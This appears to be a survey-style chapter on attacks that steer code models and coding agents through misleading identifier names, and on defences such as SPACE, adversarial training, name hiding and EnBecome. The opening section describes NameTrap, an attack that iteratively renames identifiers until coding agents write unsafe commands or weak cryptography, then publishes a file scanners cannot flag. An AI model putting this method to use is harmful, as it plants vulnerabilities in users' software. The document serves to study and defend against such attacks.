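### Steering coding agents

A coding agent reads existing files before it writes new code, so misleading names in those files can affect the code it writes. *NameTrap* uses this to introduce four kinds of flaw, including unsafe system commands and weak cryptography. The attacker takes an incomplete Python file and has an agent rename its identifiers to suggest, for example, that a command comes from a trusted source. Another session completes the file, and two security scanners check the result. If they don't find the intended flaw, the agent keeps renaming, for up to ten rounds. The attacker then publishes the renamed file without the completed code, so it contains no flaw for a scanner to find.

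The average success rate of 31.1% reported earlier comes from six agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, all running Qwen-3.5-27B. Further tests covered ten models in three of these programs. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the intended flaw in 5% to 12% of attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 33.3% of attempts in Claude Code but 8.8% in Codex, and Gemma-4-31B ranged from 11.8% to 75%. Some of this variation may be due to chance or to differences between the files, since each combination of model and program had its own set of successful renamings.

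Files prepared with one model often worked on another. For unsafe system commands, the new model wrote the flaw at least once in 171 of 261 combinations. This threshold is easy to meet, because random names produced the intended flaw in 11.8% of attempts on average, and at that rate ten attempts would yield at least one flaw about 71% of the time. In one of the more striking results, files prepared with GPT-5.4-mini in Codex succeeded 10% of the time on that model and 85% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

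Telling the agents to avoid security flaws made little difference. The average success rate across the 30 combinations of model and program fell from 22.3% to 19.2%, but the rate rose in half of them.

A model can also keep a wrong name while understanding the code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on two JavaScript programs. The model corrected wrong names in readable code, although these tests ran only once each. When it reconstructed a deliberately scrambled program, it kept wrong names such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart, often next to a comment that described the force correctly.

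Asking the model to check each name against the mathematics didn't help in any of the runs. Asking it to write a fresh implementation reduced the share of runs with wrong names from 100% to 20% on one program and to 0% on the other. The model could evidently work out what the code did, but it treated the names as part of what it had been asked to recover.

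## Defending code models against changed names

An attacker who perturbs embeddings has to turn the result back into a program, and the attack often fails at this step. A defender who trains a model on perturbed embeddings can skip the step, because training requires only a vector that the network can process and the correct answer from the original program.

### Training on vectors that match no program

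Adversarial training, the usual defence for image models, looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over the training data of

max over permitted δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, usually PGD, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, adapt this to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Their method, SPACE, gives each identifier i its own perturbation δᵢ, with one row of numbers for each subword in the name. It processes each batch of training programs as follows:

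1. Set every δᵢ to zero.
2. Add δᵢ to the embeddings of identifier i at every occurrence. Leave keywords unchanged.
3. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss, both for the weights and for each δᵢ. Store the gradient for the weights.
4. Move each δᵢ a distance η in the direction that raises the loss. If δᵢ is now longer than a limit ε, shorten it to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model has run three times, then update the weights with the average of the stored gradients.

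If gᵢ is the gradient for δᵢ, step 4 is

δᵢ ← Π( δᵢ + η gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖ )

These rules imitate renaming. In the earlier example, the variable `sum` occurred twice, with gradients (−0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Unrestricted adversarial training would push the two copies of the embedding in different directions, as if the variable had two names. SPACE adds the gradients to get (−0.5, 1), and a step of length 0.1 moves both copies from (1, 0) to about (0.96, 0.09).

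SPACE's perturbations only loosely imitate renaming. SPACE perturbs all identifiers at once, including the names of functions and classes, whereas many attacks change only local variables. It also keeps the number of subwords fixed, while a real renaming may change it. The largest difference is that SPACE's changes are much smaller. For defect detection, the step size η is 0.0005. The first of the three runs uses no perturbation, and the algorithm never uses the result of the last step, so the model trains on perturbations no longer than 0.001. In BERT-tiny, the small language model discussed in the section on rounding, a vector has to move at least 0.015 in some coordinate before it rounds to another token. CodeBERT's embeddings may have different spacing, but SPACE's perturbed vectors very probably all round back to the original names.

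Training on unreachable vectors can still be useful. The malware detector *PAD* trains against a set of vectors that includes real programs, but SPACE's set is too small to include any renamed program, so the earlier argument for PAD doesn't apply here. Any benefit must come from changing how the model behaves outside SPACE's set.

Such a change is plausible because the worst perturbation of length η raises the loss by about η‖g‖, so training against it favours weights for which the gradient g is small. The same gradient gives the first-order effect of a real renaming. In the curved-loss example, renaming `sum` to `idx` raised the loss by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If training halved the gradient and left the curvature unchanged, the rise would be 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15. But training near the original name doesn't guarantee that the loss stays flat farther away, so we can only find out by experiment whether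 the method works.

### How much SPACE helps

The table compares SPACE with other ways of training. The first column gives CodeBERT's accuracy at detecting defects. The second gives its mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100, on a Python search test that replaces the names of function arguments with `arg_0`, `arg_1` and so on. The third gives the percentage success rate of the ALERT attack against GraphCodeBERT on defect detection, and lower is better.

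| Training | Defect accuracy | Search with renamed arguments | ALERT success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.08 | 27.2 | 76.95 |
| With extra transformed programs | 63.25 | – | 75.91 |
| Random perturbation of all tokens | 64.02 | – | 74.75 |
| Worst-case perturbation of all tokens | 64.85 | 28.3 | 73.53 |
| Random perturbation under SPACE's rules | 64.57 | – | 69.54 |
| SPACE | 66.01 | 32.6 | 65.89 |

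The defect data is Devign, although the paper calls it Defects4J, the name of a well-known collection of Java bugs. The paper cites the article that introduced Devign, and its appendix describes C functions that security researchers labelled by hand, from projects such as QEMU and FFmpeg.

The gain in accuracy is less certain than it looks, because Li and colleagues trained each model only once and SPACE's lead over unrestricted perturbation is about 31 of the 2,700 test functions. Random perturbations under SPACE's rules produce almost two thirds of the gain over ordinary training, which means much of that gain doesn't depend on finding the worst-case perturbation.

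The search test is better evidence for restricting perturbation to identifiers. Unrestricted perturbation raised the score by 1.1 points, while SPACE raised it by 5.4. On GraphCodeBERT, the gains were 2.6 and 6.1 points, respectively. However, the test uses fixed placeholders rather than searching for the most harmful names.

ALERT does search for them. Here too, random perturbations confined to identifiers protected the model better than worst-case perturbations of every token, so which tokens were perturbed mattered more than the direction of the perturbation. The figures for ordinary training match those Yang and colleagues published for ALERT, except for two swapped digits in a result not shown here, which suggests that Li and colleagues copied them instead of attacking their own model. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because the model they trained on extra transformed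 programs was almost as vulnerable, at 75.91%.

Even with the SPACE defense, the ALERT attack made about two thirds of GraphCodeBERT's correct answers wrong. The model was right on 66.12% of the functions before the attack and only about 23% after it, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no task.

### Training on real altered programs

A developer can also train on programs that an attacker could actually write. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do this with the program sketches described earlier, training on the completed program with the highest loss. The table gives F1 scores on the small Java dataset, before and after an attack that makes one change.

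| Training | seq2seq, before | seq2seq, after | code2seq, before | code2seq, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 | 23.3 | 41.4 | 24.6 |
| With one random variant per program | 38.8 | 27.8 | 42.3 | 23.4 |
| Worst sketch, random tokens | 40.0 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 |
| Worst sketch, tokens chosen by gradient | 40.7 | 32.0 | 43.6 | 31.6 |

The full method gave the best protection for both models. Across four datasets, it raised the score under attack by about 14 points for seq2seq and 6 for code2seq. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that code2seq benefits less because a single change to a program can alter many of the syntax-tree paths the model uses as input.

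Li and colleagues cite these experiments when they warn that training on transformed programs can reduce accuracy. Adding random variants did lower the F1 score on unaltered programs in two of the eight combinations of model and dataset, but training on the worst variant raised it in seven and lowered it by 0.1 in the eighth. Their argument that SPACE is more convenient is stronger, since it needs only a few extra lines of code in the training loop and no prepared sketches.

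Preparing sketches for only one change at a time limits their number, and the training still protects against attacks that make several changes. On another Java dataset, an attack with five changes cut the ordinary seq2seq model's score from 32.3 to 9.8. The adversarially trained model's score fell from 37.8 to 29.7, although it had never trained on more than one change per program.

A stronger attack also makes better training data. Srikant and colleagues trained seq2seq on Python functions altered either by Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack or by their own. They then measured the share of output words that each attack could change at one site:

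| Training | Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack | Srikant and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.87 | 30.25 |
| On the older attack | 17.99 | 19.11 |
| On the newer attack | 12.73 | 13.75 |

The two kinds of training improved robustness against the newer attack by about 11 and 16 points. Oddly, training on the older attack improved robustness against that same attack by less than two points. The success rate counts only words that the model predicted correctly before the attack, so it doesn't measure whether either kind of training made the model worse on ordinary code.

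### Hiding names and filtering out odd ones

A model that never receives variable names can't be affected by changes to them. Yefet and colleagues tested two forms of this defence on code2vec. One replaces every variable name with the "unknown" token only when the model is in use. The other also does so during training, so the model learns to work without names.

They compared both with a filter that hides only the name that fits the program worst. For each variable z, the filter computes the distance between the embedding of z and the average embedding of all the other identifiers and literals:

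‖ average of the other embeddings − e_z ‖

If the largest of these distances exceeds a threshold, the filter replaces the corresponding variable's name with "unknown". Suppose a method contains `sum`, `idx` and a variable that an attacker has renamed to `data`. With the embeddings from the four-name example, the average of `sum` and `idx` is (0.9, 0.3), and `data`, at (0, 2), is about 1.9 away. The distances for `sum` and `idx` are about 1.4 and 0.5. With a threshold of 1.5, the filter would replace only `data`.

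The remaining defences retrain the model. Adversarial training adds the loss on a renamed version of each program to the loss on the original, which makes training about three times slower. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model normally, then makes one pass over altered programs only. Reducing the vocabulary removes rare names, which the model learns poorly.

The table gives the F1 score without an attack and the percentage of predictions that survive DAMP's renaming attacks.

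| Defence | F1, no attack | Survive non-targeted attack | Survive target `run` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.00 | 51.52 |
| Names hidden in use only | 79.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Names hidden in training and use | 90.40 | 100 | 100 |
| Outlier filter | 97.92 | 74.35 | 96.49 |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80 | 94.48 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.59 | 68.94 |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 | 92.66 | 6.56 | 45.78 |
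| Vocabulary of 100,000 | 98.99 | 2.61 | 32.48 |

The test contains only methods that the undefended model named correctly. A retrained model is therefore penalized for any of these it gets wrong but gets no credit for methods that only it names correctly, so the table probably overstates how much retraining hurts performance.

The outlier filter seems to offer the best compromise, but Yefet and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to code2vec and not to the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could remove every name beyond the threshold from DAMP's ranking and try the best remaining names. DAMP's usual choices may be especially easy to catch, because its score favours long embeddings and these tend to lie far from the average. Adversarial training has no separate component to keep secret, so its 68.80% is more trustworthy.

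The filter's protection also varies between targets. With `mergeFrom` as the target, the share of surviving predictions rose from 10.39% to 99.98%. With `load`, it rose only from 55.65% to 60.27%, while adversarial training reached 88.29%.

Hiding names hurts performance more when the task depends on them. *CLARC* (2026) reports that every model did much worse on versions of its C and C++ search benchmark with neutral or random identifiers. OASIS's performance fell least among the open models when the names were random, which the paper credits to training data designed for robustness. Ideally, a defense would keep helpful names and ignore misleading ones. Le and colleagues describe Cream, a 2023 framework that tries to separate the two influences.

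Another option is to give the model more information about a program's structure, so that it relies less on names. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) compares language models with 7 billion parameters on code summarisation, using another language model to score the summaries. When random identifiers replaced function and variable names, the score of a fine-tuned model that read only text fell by 15.2%, while the score of one that also received a graph of the code fell by 0.3%. Random names are a weaker test than names an attacker has chosen to mislead that model.

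### A guarantee for a limited number of names

All these results come from particular attacks, and a better attack might do more damage. Han and colleagues try to prove that no attack on a few names can succeed. Their defence, EnBecome, works without retraining the model or accessing its weights. It makes 100 copies of the program. In each copy, it randomly selects 90% of the identifiers and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them. The name `env` might become `enQv` or `nv`, with the same change at every occurrence. The model classifies all the copies, and EnBecome returns the majority answer. This can work because an attacker's carefully chosen name often loses its effect when a few letters change.

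The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for defect detection with CodeBERT. RoPGen is an earlier defence that retrains the model on programs rewritten in different coding styles.

| Attack | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | EnBecome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.12 | 20.50 | 23.40 | 8.80 |
| ALERT | 46.80 | 21.47 | 29.85 | 8.74 |
| CODA | 44.39 | 23.34 | 28.64 | 11.70 |

EnBecome lowered the attacks' average success rate from 42.43% to 9.74%. The paper's summary reports a 0.29% drop in accuracy, but its results show a rise of that size, from 61.86% to 62.15%. Accuracy may not have fallen because names contribute little to this model's correct answers. On CodeChef, a different set of programs, the defence lowered accuracy by 4.26%.

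Han and colleagues don't specify whether the attacks searched for names that would fool the vote or only for names that would fool the undefended model. If the attacks targeted only the undefended model, an attacker who can query the defended model might do considerably better.

The guarantee rests on a counting argument. Suppose a program has h identifiers, and each copy shows the model k of them and hides the rest. If an attacker changes r identifiers, some copies will hide all the changed names, and those copies look the same as they would for the original program. The share of copies in which at least one changed name remains visible is

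β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from h. Let p be the probability that the model classifies a random copy correctly, with lower and upper limits p_low and p_high estimated from the 100 copies. The theorem states that the majority answer can't change if

p_low − β · p_high > 0.5

For example, suppose a program has six identifiers and each copy leaves one of them visible. If all 100 copies give the right answer, p_low is about 0.93 and p_high is almost exactly 1, at the confidence level Han and colleagues use. For r = 1, β is 1/6 and the left side is about 0.77. For r = 2 it is 0.60, and for r = 3 it is 0.43. The attacker can therefore rename any two identifiers to anything without changing the majority answer, but the theorem does not guarantee this for three.

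On average, the reported guarantee covers 1.63 of 6.55 identifiers for defect detection and 2.39 of 8.20 for clone detection. MHM and ALERT can rename more variables than that, so the guarantee does not cover much of the measured protection.

The proof also doesn't fully match the method. It requires copies of the original and attacked programs to be identical once the changed names are hidden. EnBecome edits names instead of hiding them, so `mp3` might become `mpQ3`, which still contains most of the name the attacker chose. A version that replaced the selected names with a fixed symbol would meet this requirement.

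The algebra has a second gap. Multiplying β by p_high assumes the model is no more likely to be right when a changed name would be visible than when it wouldn't. This assumption fails if the attacker changes the name the model relies on. Subtracting β alone would be safe, and would make little difference when nearly all the copies agree. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is approximate, but they still call changes within the radius "provably ineffective" in the abstract.

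Even a sound certificate might be a poor measure of how well a model resists practical attacks. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) examined this type of defence, which averages a classifier's answers over random changes to its input. They found that the settings that give the strongest certificates differ greatly from those that best stop black-box attacks while preserving accuracy.

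EnBecome also shifts computation from training to use. For defect detection, classifying the 100 copies of a program takes 0.72 seconds, compared with about 0.015 seconds per program for a model trained with SPACE. Han and colleagues count creating the copies as preparation, at 1,328 seconds for 1,000 test programs, but a defender has to repeat that work for every new program, which brings the total to about two seconds each. SPACE's extra training takes 2,240 seconds once, so SPACE takes less total time after roughly 1,100 programs.

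### Changes that a defence for names doesn't cover

Hiding variable names makes code2vec immune to the insertion of an unused variable, because that attack works through the variable's name. It doesn't stop attacks that insert other kinds of text. Srikant and colleagues' attack, which can also insert print statements, still worked on a model trained with placeholders for names. Sun and colleagues hid most of a detector's findings by putting a string in a comment, and neither SPACE's perturbations nor EnBecome's edits would change that comment.

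Defences against changed names may also miss structural rewrites, since STRIKE sometimes succeeds without renaming anything. EnBecome did well against CODA, which rewrites loops and renames variables, but the defence may have worked only by disrupting the new names.

Training on names may also give some protection against other changes. Li and colleagues tested SPACE on code search with a combination of three transformations from Ramakrishnan and colleagues' work. With SPACE, CodeBERT's average loss fell from 5.5 points to 1.9. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' three most damaging transformations all insert code, but Li and colleagues also mention renaming identifiers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement applies to changes other than renaming.

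A more direct approach is to include other changes in the training data, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues do with print statements, dead code and try-catch blocks. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) describes how to train a model to give equivalent programs similar vectors. Its examples cover renamed variables, equivalent loops, reversed branches and different ways of writing an increment. The developer still has to choose the transformations in advance, and an attacker can look for one left out of training, such as replacing a library call with an equivalent one.
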